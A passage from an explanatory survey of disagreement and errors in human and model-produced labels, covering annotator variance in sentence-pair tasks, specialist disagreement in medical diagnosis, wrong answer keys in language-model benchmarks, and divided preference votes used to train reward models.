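To separate the terms, researchers need repeat labels from the same person as well as many votes. Suppose someone chooses contradiction for the newspaper pair when most people choose neutral. If they choose contradiction again a month later, a personal reading is more likely, but if they switch to neutral, the first answer was probably a slip. To tell a reading of this pair from a general habit, researchers also need labels from that person and from others for many other items. ChaosNLI has many labels per pair, but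 they cannot show whether the same person would give the same answer twice.

Chew and colleagues tested their model on the VariErr data. In one analysis, they estimated how much a judge's acceptance of an explanation varies with the judge, the item and the writer. The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between pairings of writer and judge, and 0.02 between writers. They conclude that individual readings fit these data better than one shared truth does.

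The figures support a more mixed conclusion. By the researchers' criterion, if people read the sentences in their own ways, the variance between writers and between pairings should be much larger than the variance between items, but it is much smaller. The large variance between judges shows that some people accept explanations more readily than others, but they may still read the sentences the same way. All these estimates are uncertain because there were only four annotators. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people may keep agreeing because they share a shortcut or had the same training, and they describe the result as evidence for human label variation but not proof of it.

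Annotators who work from a reference answer may differ less in strictness. Kellert and colleagues had four students score survey answers about COVID-19 against official health advice, and differences between the students' average scores explained only 1 per cent of the variance in the scores. The question being scored explained 34 per cent, partly because more people knew the answers to some questions than to others.

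The VariErr data also lack the repeated labels that the model needs, because the annotators judged their earlier explanations without labelling the pairs again. Chew and colleagues instead scored each label twice, once with its explanation taken into account and once without, and treated the two scores as if they came from separate occasions. A direct test would have the same people label the same pairs twice before they see anyone else's reasons.

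## Medical labels on which specialists disagree

Medical specialists have years of training, but they often agree no more than the annotators who judged sentence pairs, most of whom were crowd workers or students. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, cite a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34 among pathologists diagnosing abnormal growths in breast tissue, and 0.28 among psychiatrists diagnosing major depression. They then tested what happens when models learn from specialists who disagree.

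### One model for each consultant

Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital labelled the same 60 sets of patient readings by how ill the patient was, from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each set gave the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and oxygen supply, and the doses of two drugs that support the circulation. Doctors regularly use these six readings for this purpose, and the researchers kept the task simple to limit disagreement.

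Fleiss' kappa on the Glasgow data was only 0.383. One consultant gave two of the 60 cases a C and six an E, while another gave 22 a C and one an E.

The researchers trained a separate random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each consultant's labels. They ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48, so some pairs agreed no more often than expected by chance.

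Carelessness may explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. Each model had only 60 training cases, so a few careless labels could change it noticeably, and no consultant labelled the same case twice. The researchers also measured learnability, which is how well a model trained on some of a consultant's labels could predict the rest. Labels from the consultant who gave two Cs and from the one who gave 22 both did well on this test, so each consultant was following a pattern. The kappa between their models on the Bern records was still only 0.27.

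### Whether consensus gave the best model

Hospitals often settle such differences by following the most senior doctor or taking a majority vote. Sylolypavan and colleagues could not test seniority directly because the labels were anonymous, but they did test majority voting. A model trained on the majority labels of all 11 consultants had an F1 score of 0.254 on the Bern records. Another, trained on the majority labels of only the consultants whose labels were highly learnable, scored 0.438 and beat nearly all the individual consultants' models. The researchers conclude that hard-to-learn labels should be left out before taking a majority vote.

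The full vote did not produce the best model on this test, but the test is a poor guide to whose judgement was better. The researchers counted only A as correct for patients who left alive and only E for those who died, so every B, C or D was a mistake. A model that labelled every patient A would have scored 0.5, more than the model from either vote. The full vote may have done badly partly because it rarely produced an E. For example, if four consultants choose E, five choose D and two choose C, the majority label is D.

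In a second test, the researchers averaged each model's predictions over five hours and used milder cut-offs, so that a patient no longer needed an extreme grade to count as leaving or dying. The selective vote then did only slightly better than the full one. The correlation between a consultant's learnability and the model's score on the Bern patients fell from 0.51 to −0.51. With only 11 consultants, either correlation could be due to chance. Learnability may also be higher for consultants who use simple rules, since a doctor who weighs several readings together is harder to imitate than one who looks mainly at a single drug dose.

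### Discussion instead of a vote

Specialists can talk through their disagreements. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared grading with and without such discussion for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists graded photographs of the back of the eye on a five-step scale from no disease to the most advanced form. They then discussed every image on which they had differed until all three agreed.

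Discussion changed the majority grade for 113 of 1,813 images, or 6 per cent. In 97 of these cases the new grade was more severe, and in 80 the majority had seen no retinopathy. The panel finally graded 210 images as moderate or worse, and the majority vote had put 25 of those in a milder category.

The study gives reasons for a related set of differences, between the panel's final grades and the majority vote of three other ophthalmologists. A retina specialist reviewed all 193 and chose the likeliest reason for each:

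| Likely reason | Differences | Panel's grade more severe | Panel's grade less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Real damage or an artefact, such as dust on the lens | 39 | 6 | 33 |
| Haemorrhage or microaneurysm | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Extent of the damage | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Haemorrhage or not | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Discussion has an advantage over voting when only one of three specialists spots a microaneurysm, because that person can point it out to the others instead of being outvoted. Other disagreements came from the grading scale, whose official definitions didn't settle whether a photograph with many haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. The panel therefore agreed on more precise definitions. Another panel might have drawn the line elsewhere, and Krause and colleagues recommend comparing different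 panels. The specialists said they had been more precise than doctors usually are in everyday practice.

The researchers also scored three models against both sets of labels. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to one without it. For moderate or worse retinopathy, the results were:

| Model | AUC with majority labels | AUC with discussed labels |
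|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The choice of labels changed the AUC by at most 0.018, but it had a larger effect on which improvements the researchers could detect. For mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 with the discussed labels, but only slightly with the majority labels. At the original resolution, a microaneurysm could be smaller than one pixel. The majority had probably overlooked many microaneurysms that the model could find in sharper images, so finding them lowered the model's score against the majority labels.

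### Replacing one diagnosis with a distribution

Discussion can't settle a case if the photograph doesn't contain the answer. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied photographs of skin conditions for which dermatologists had listed possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, from a choice of 419. Six dermatologists gave these answers for one patient:

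| Dermatologist | Most likely | Next | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical naevus | – |
| 3 | Haemangioma | Melanocytic naevus, melanoma or bruising | – |
| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag | – | – |
| 5 | Melanoma | – | – |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Melanocytic naevus |

Melanoma is a dangerous cancer, while a haemangioma is a benign growth of blood vessels. The usual way to combine dermatologists' ranked lists of possible conditions gives a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place. In one case with lists from six dermatologists, haemangioma gets 3.5 points and melanoma about 3.3 if tied conditions each get the full points for their place. The label is therefore "haemangioma", although five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma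 and only four listed haemangioma.

Stutz and colleagues replace this label with a distribution. A statistical model uses the dermatologists' lists to generate 1,000 possible sets of probabilities for the 419 conditions. In some sets haemangioma is the most likely diagnosis, and in others melanoma is. A classifier that makes three guesses is then scored by how often they include the most likely diagnosis:

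score for a case = number of sets whose most likely diagnosis is among the guesses / 1,000

For this patient, one classifier guessed haemangioma and two kinds of naevus (mole), and another guessed haemangioma, melanoma and one kind of naevus. If the label is "haemangioma", both are right. When the guesses are scored against the distribution instead, the classifier that included melanoma scores 100 per cent and the one that left it out scores 70 per cent. A different statistical model gives 99 and 52 per cent, so the scores also depend on assumptions about how dermatologists form their lists.

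Researchers must also decide how far to trust the dermatologists. With complete trust, all the sets are identical and the method reduces to using one label. Nobody knows the right level of trust, so the team tried several. At a medium level, the most likely diagnosis was substantially uncertain for at least a quarter of the cases. A classifier's accuracy over the whole test differed by up to four percentage points between the least and most favourable sets. Scores for individual patients can vary much more, but these differences partly cancel out across many patients. Accuracy measured against single labels was usually higher than the average over the sets, so the standard test made the classifiers look better than this method does.

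Asking more dermatologists would make the sets more alike, but it wouldn't necessarily make the diagnosis clearer. If 1,000 dermatologists split 55% to 45% between haemangioma and melanoma, haemangioma would come first in nearly every set, and the score would show the case as settled. The team therefore also checked whether a classifier's top two or three guesses matched the two or three most likely diagnoses. The classifiers were far less accurate on this measure, and their ranking changed.

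Two other dermatologists informally reviewed cases with especially uncertain labels and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a little to mistakes. Several diagnoses may therefore be defensible, as with other human label variation. But this patient's growth either was or wasn't a melanoma, while nobody can check whether the person in the parachute example was "falling to safety".

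### Checking a label against something else

A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample, gives much better evidence about whether a growth is a melanoma. The dermatologists' lists record only what they thought of the photographs, however a researcher combines them. A model's accuracy against such labels measures how closely it agrees with the dermatologists. Högberg and colleagues point out that this is a problem for developers who want a model to surpass human experts. If a model correctly identifies a melanoma that the dermatologists took for a haemangioma, its score goes down.

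Comparisons between doctors and models are also hard to interpret when the reference panel disagrees. Rikhye and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap*, report how often the panel's diagnosis was among a dermatologist's or model's three guesses. In one of their two datasets, individual dermatologists scored 91.5 per cent and the model 81.6 per cent when the panel was unanimous. When all the panel members disagreed, the dermatologists scored 61.6 per cent and the model 63.0. The model may be as good as dermatologists on hard cases, but the answer key is also least reliable for those cases. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that if the key is uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. The dermatologists in Rikhye and colleagues' study still scored well above that level.

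Researchers still test current models against doctors' opinions. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses a public collection with 716 cases that three dermatologists had each reviewed. The researchers began with the 318 cases in which all three considered the photographs good enough to grade. The public files merge the three doctors' diagnoses into one list, so the researchers had to infer who made each diagnosis from the order of the confidence scores.

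Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a large American hospital for 11 months as they assessed five AI tools for radiology. The tools' makers had reported high accuracy, but all five disappointed the managers when the hospital tested them. The table shows where the labels came from:

| Tool's task | Labels used by its makers | Labels used by the hospital |
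|---|---|---|
| Outline brain tumours | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Estimate bone age from hand X-rays | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Find urgent chest X-rays | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
| Find cancer in mammograms | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist |
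| Classify lumps in breast ultrasound | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist |

For the two breast cancer tools, the hospital mostly relied on a radiologist's opinion instead of an outside check, because biopsies and long-term records were expensive or hard to get. When a tool and a radiologist differed, the managers often couldn't tell which was wrong. One manager said the mammogram tool and the radiologists had both been wrong many times.

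Researchers have to make choices even when they base labels on a biopsy or a later outcome. Suppose 1,000 women have mammograms, and doctors confirm cancer in seven within 120 days and in three more within a year. A tool that flags only these ten has three false alarms if the cut-off is 120 days and none if it is a year. The longer period includes more cancers that doctors missed at first, but it may also include some that weren't yet visible on the mammogram. Doctors usually order a biopsy only when something looks suspicious, so biopsies alone reveal little about the other women. Lebovitz and colleagues add that some patients never return. These patients may have been diagnosed correctly, recovered despite a wrong diagnosis, or become worse.

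An outcome can also measure something different from what the annotators judged. The Glasgow consultants rated how ill patients were, but the researchers checked their models against whether patients in Bern left intensive care or died there. Doctors decide when a patient can leave, so that outcome is partly another medical opinion, and the Bern records don't show whether patients had to return. Death is a more objective outcome, but it also depends on the treatment a patient receives after the readings.

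Some labels have no independent check. Radiologists estimate a child's bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with pictures in an atlas, and they don't all use the same atlas.

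## Answer keys and preference labels for language models

Many benchmarks for language models are exams with an answer key. In one question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the task is to work out how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the official answer is 150, apparently because the question's author counted only one apple a day for Nancy. Checking this label requires only simple multiplication, not specialist knowledge, yet a later multiple-choice version still marks 150 as correct and does not include 240 among the options.

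In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found this question and hundreds of others with doubtful labels by looking for items on which better models scored lower than weaker ones.

### How better models expose a wrong key

Psychologists use item response theory to analyse exams. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of who answered which questions correctly. The Rasch model, which Davani and colleagues applied to hate speech labels, is a simple item response model.

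Land and Bikel gave 114 models 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests in mathematics and science, and the other four ask which response to a prompt is best. They used this formula:

chance of matching the key = c + (d − c) × σ(a × (θ − b))

θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A very weak model matches the key with probability c, which is 0.25 if it guesses among four options, and a very strong model matches it with probability d.

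With a correct key, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted the formula to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the item if 0 fitted better. Here is an invented four-option question with a = 2, b = 0.5 and c = 0.25:

| Model's ability | Chance of a match if d = 1 | Chance of a match if d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
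| 2 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

A pattern in which only the weakest of these three models matches the key is about 50 times as likely with d = 0. By contrast, when a hard question has a correct key, the few models that match it are mostly strong ones.

The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 items it could analyse. Of the flagged items, 81 per cent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95 per cent were mislabelled.

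These percentages depend on verdicts from GPT-5.4, which read other strong models' arguments for and against each key. If strong models share a mistake, the method will flag a correct label and GPT-5.4 may well confirm the flag. Land and Bikel read the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes gave a verdict for the key when both answers were acceptable.

Land and Bikel made an exception for GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, and assumed its answer keys were right. The method still flagged six of its 165 questions. On these, weak models seemed to guess, while strong models chose the same plausible alternative to the keyed answer. The models' answers alone can't show whether the strong models were right or had all been misled by the same wrong answer, so Land and Bikel treat the flagged questions as candidates for review.

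A much simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten best models' answers differ from the answer key, does almost as well. Of the top 874 items in this ranking, 78.6 per cent are mislabelled or subjective.

### Where the errors came from

The most common source of questionable labels was a mechanical rule for building the benchmark. RM-Bench tests whether reward models, which score responses, weight facts more heavily than style. Its hard version pairs a very short correct response with a detailed one that contains planted errors. Some of the short responses are too short to be useful. For a question about making escargot, the response labelled "better" is a one-sentence summary and the one labelled "worse" is a full recipe. The method flagged nearly a third of the conversation items in this version. Many of these labels record which response has the planted errors but are a poor guide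 to which response is better.

Other errors, like the one in the apples item, came from older datasets. A last group of items has no single best answer. In one, a carriage costs $15 for the first paid hour and "each hour after that is twice the cost". Three paid hours cost $75 if every later hour costs $30, or $105 if the price doubles each hour. The answer key has $75, but most models answered $105.

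Wrong labels can also help identify models that have learned a benchmark's labelling patterns. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78 per cent of the flagged preference labels, while similar models agreed with 38 per cent. It may have trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not check, because the training data are not public.

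### Three lexicographers and 363 words

In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) also used models to find suspect labels but left the decisions to people. In their task, a system reads a sentence and chooses the right sense of a word from WordNet, the database that supplied ImageNet's class names. In one sentence, American companies won stakes in two of "10 auctioned fields". The old label gave "fields" the sense of land cleared of trees, but these were oil fields.

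The team started from 4,917 items that other researchers had already corrected in 2022. Eight versions of GPT-5.5 answered each item, and the team flagged the 363 items on which at least six of the eight answers did not match the label. Three professional lexicographers then chose a sense for each flagged item. If at least two chose the same sense, that sense became the label. This changed 211 labels and confirmed 96. The team removed the other 56 items, either because at least two lexicographers found no answer possible or because all three chose differently.

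The table shows how the same predictions score against the three sets of labels:

| System | Original labels, per cent | 2022 labels, per cent | 2026 labels, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |

SANDWiCH and ConSeC are specialised systems trained on older human labels. SANDWiCH ranks first of 11 systems on the original labels and sixth on the newly corrected ones, but it was already sixth on the 2022 labels. The new correction moved GPT-5.5 from third place to first, although the top three are too close to separate statistically. The correction therefore raised the language models' scores more than it changed their order.

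Philippov and colleagues also considered whether models had memorised the old labels, which were public. A model that repeats memorised labels should lose points when the labels change. GPT-5.5 instead gained 190 items and lost only five, but this is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems, because an item reached the lexicographers only if GPT-5.5 had mostly rejected its old label. Claude Fable 5 gained 177 items and lost 17, which is more convincing because it was not used to choose the items. Neither result shows whether models memorised any of the 4,554 labels that nobody reviewed.

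The lexicographers often disagreed too, and all three chose the same sense for only 35.5 per cent of the flagged items. In one item, a quotation ends with "says Ray White", and they could not tell whether White had spoken or written the words, which WordNet treats as different senses of "say". When the team merged closely related senses, unanimous agreement rose to 63.1 per cent. The leading models' average accuracy on the 307 reviewed items that remained rose from 66 to 87 per cent.

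Merging answers can only raise these figures, so the team tried 1,000 random merges with groups of the same sizes. These raised accuracy by 9 or 10 points on average, about half as much as the real merges. The real merges therefore removed distinctions that people and models confuse. The team had designed the merged list for its own company's dictionary, but three public lists also raised accuracy, to between 78 and 81 per cent.

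### MMLU-Redux and later audits

Because the lexicographers reviewed only disputed items, their corrections can't show how many labels in the whole benchmark are wrong. An earlier audit could estimate this because it used random samples. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a popular exam for language models. They estimated that 6.49 per cent of MMLU questions contain errors, including unclear wording and more than one right answer. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were flawed, including one whose answer gave sending the American army to West Africa as the way to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

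The checked questions are known as MMLU-Redux. When Gema and colleagues kept only the sound virology questions, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to joint first. But only 43 questions remained, and the models in joint first and fifth place differed by a single answer. Removing flawed questions can't fully explain some other changes. GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91 to 43 per cent, a drop that removal alone could cause only if at least 84 of the 100 questions were flawed. Some other difference probably contributed, perhaps in how the researchers ran the models or read their answers.

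Later projects tried to reduce expert work. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) describes a Korean benchmark built from official professional licence exams, whose answers the government controls. The benchmark leaves out questions with more than one accepted answer. An official key settles what counts as correct in the exam, though examiners can make mistakes too.

*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested automatic error detection against the MMLU-Redux experts' verdicts. The experts had found flaws in nine of 373 questions, and the automatic signals caught between two and four of those nine. One combination of signals flagged 11 questions, of which four were flawed. That is far better than picking questions at random, but it missed the other five flawed questions.

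### Choosing the better of two responses

Many requests to a chatbot have no answer key. Developers therefore show annotators two responses to the same request and ask which is better. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The usual formula for the reward model, called Bradley-Terry, is:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

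Suppose someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response has 356 words and the other has 53. Six out of ten annotators prefer the short one, so a majority vote labels it as better. If annotators split the same way on 1,000 similar requests, all 1,000 majority labels will favour the short response, and the reward model will learn that short responses almost always win.

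Training on every vote avoids this exaggeration. The best score difference is then ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. But it would also be 0.41 if every annotator had only a slight preference and chose the short response six times out of ten. Few users would then mind which response they got, whereas in the first case four in ten would consistently get the one they like less.

Average ratings hide disagreement in the same way. If four people rate one response 5, 5, 1 and 1, and another 3, 3, 3 and 3, both responses average 3. The first might be a refusal that two people consider responsible and two consider useless.

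The pair of necklace responses comes from *Diverging Preferences*, in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual votes from two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, between three and five people rated both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. Annotators preferred different responses in 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which everyone's preference was slight or absent. The researchers then looked for the causes in a sample of these pairs. The table shows some of them, and a pair can have more than one:

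| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref, per cent | HelpSteer2, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Unclear request | 20 | 22 |
| Errors in a response | 14 | 24 |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16 | 0 |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preferences rather than annotator error. The size of the length effect makes this plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. They also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other.

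Reward models' scores seemed to barely reflect disagreement among annotators. One model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings gave the two responses in a pair scores that differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed, and by 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. A chatbot trained on such scores gets almost as much reward for taking one side of a divided question as for giving a response that everyone prefers.

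One remedy is to predict a range of scores instead of one. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts scores with several peaks more often when people's ratings are more divided. But such a model needs several judgements of the same response. In one of the four datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), most pairs had only one annotator each. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), annotators for human preference datasets can also rarely say that they have no preference.

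### Preferences that annotators could not express

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected many more judgements for some requests in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Their dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, and people gave written reasons for 44 per cent of all judgements. These reasons could help to distinguish considered preferences from careless clicks, as the explanations did for sentence pairs.

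The study also found that extra votes cannot reveal a preference for a kind of response the model never generates. When someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, some people would want a response that draws on religious faith, and others a secular one. If the model generates only secular responses, annotators can't record a preference for a religious one. ImageNet's annotators were similarly limited because they could not suggest other names.

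The team showed 15,000 people responses written to reflect different values, and compared their choices with the responses of 21 language models. People's choices varied widely within every country. The models' English responses almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. When a model generated four responses in the usual way, 60 to 80 per cent of the sets had none that reflected traditional values, or none that stressed economic and physical security.

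GPT-4o classified the models' responses for this comparison, and it was right on 80 to 91 per cent of responses whose values were known. The 41 per cent is therefore approximate, but an error rate of that size is unlikely to explain such a one-sided pattern. Asking one model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15 to 60 per cent.

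A single reward score is easiest to defend when one response is false, or when a developer has written rules on what to refuse and annotators only apply them. If the average preference on length doesn't suit a user, the harm is small because they can ask for a shorter answer, but a user whose reasonable request the chatbot refuses may have no such remedy. Outsiders can't easily find out whose preferences a chatbot has learned. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis showing that developers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

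### Models in place of annotators

The best evidence here for letting models replace annotators comes from another experiment by Philippov and colleagues. They had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor, a training set of 226,036 words with human sense labels, at a cost of $866. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the old label for 21.3 per cent of the words. The team then retrained three older systems on the new labels, changing nothing else. The systems' accuracy rose by 2.4 to 3.4 points on the original human-labelled test and by 5.3 to 6.2 points on the 2022 labels.

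No language model had helped to make either test, so copying GPT-5.5's peculiarities should not have raised the scores. The new labels must have been better for training on the whole. The retrained systems gained at least 11.7 points on words used in a less common sense, but lost between 0.5 and 3.3 points on words used in their most common sense. No lexicographer checked the new training labels, so nobody knows how many of the changes were right.

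Models also did well in a small check of a medical benchmark. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians reviewed seven labels that an automated audit had flagged as wrong, and agreed with the audit every time. Some of the questions could not be answered from the information given, and the researchers suggest making "not available" the correct answer to these.

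Models are less reliable at checking labels when the label is a preference. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 labels to be wrong in the test portion of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences. Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick then judged the same pairs. All three models agreed on only 48 per cent of the pairs, and together they confirmed 38 errors. The models differed mainly in how strict they were, so the number of "errors" depends heavily on which model does the checking. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found a similar conflict between GPT-4's preference ratings and a separate reward model's scores.

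Models may agree because they share a bias. On the reviewed word senses, the average kappa was 0.79 between leading models, 0.60 between lexicographers, and 0.55 between a lexicographer and a model. In one case, all three leading models took "negotiation" in "negotiation text" to mean a discussion, while all three lexicographers took it to mean the activity of negotiating. The nine models that judged sentence pairs had the same problem. Models can still suggest answers that people missed, as GPT-4o did for ImageNet, and they can label far more data than people can.

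### When a model helps to write its own exam

If a model helps to correct a benchmark that later tests it, the corrections can favour it even when every one of them is right. Suppose a key has 200 wrong answers. Models A and B each give the right answer to 120 of these questions and repeat the wrong one for the other 80. They are both right on 60 of the questions. Reviewers now correct the key, but only for the 120 questions on which A disagreed with it:

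| Key | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 80 |
| Corrected only where A disagreed | 200 | 80 |
| Fully corrected | 120 | 120 |

The models are equally good, but A now appears far better. It gets credit for its 120 right answers and the 80 mistakes it shares with the key. Reviewers who know nothing about A would produce the same result, because they never see those 80 questions.

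Blind review keeps reviewers from deferring to a model or to the old label. Philippov and colleagues' lexicographers worked separately and did not know the old label or which sense any model preferred. GPT-5.5, which had chosen the items for review, matched only 66.1 per cent of their final labels on those items. Claude Fable 5 matched 68.1 per cent, so the decisions did not obviously favour GPT-5.5.

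The review was not completely blind, because to make long lists easier to read, the software highlighted senses that were plausible according to the earlier annotation or the models. The team warned the lexicographers in the instructions that a highlight was not a hint, but did not test whether highlighting influenced their choices. One of the three lexicographers was a co-author of the study.

To estimate what GPT-5.5 had missed, the team checked the 4,554 unreviewed labels against five other model families. All five rejected the same label in 16 cases, and at least four did so in 51. Both counts are small, but GPT-5.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by only about 33 items. The five families may also share some of GPT-5.5's mistakes.

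*From Small to Large* (2026) applied blinding to a model instead of a person. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the keys of 612 medical questions without seeing other models' answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, confirmed 125 of Claude's 136 objections. Removing those questions raised the scores of all 12 tested models by two or three points and barely changed their ranking. Hiding the other models' answers prevented Claude from copying them, but it couldn't remove errors Claude had learned from training data similar to theirs. The audit included 60 random questions on which every model's answer had matched the key. Having doctors check such questions would be a better test, because they might notice a mistake shared by the models and the key.
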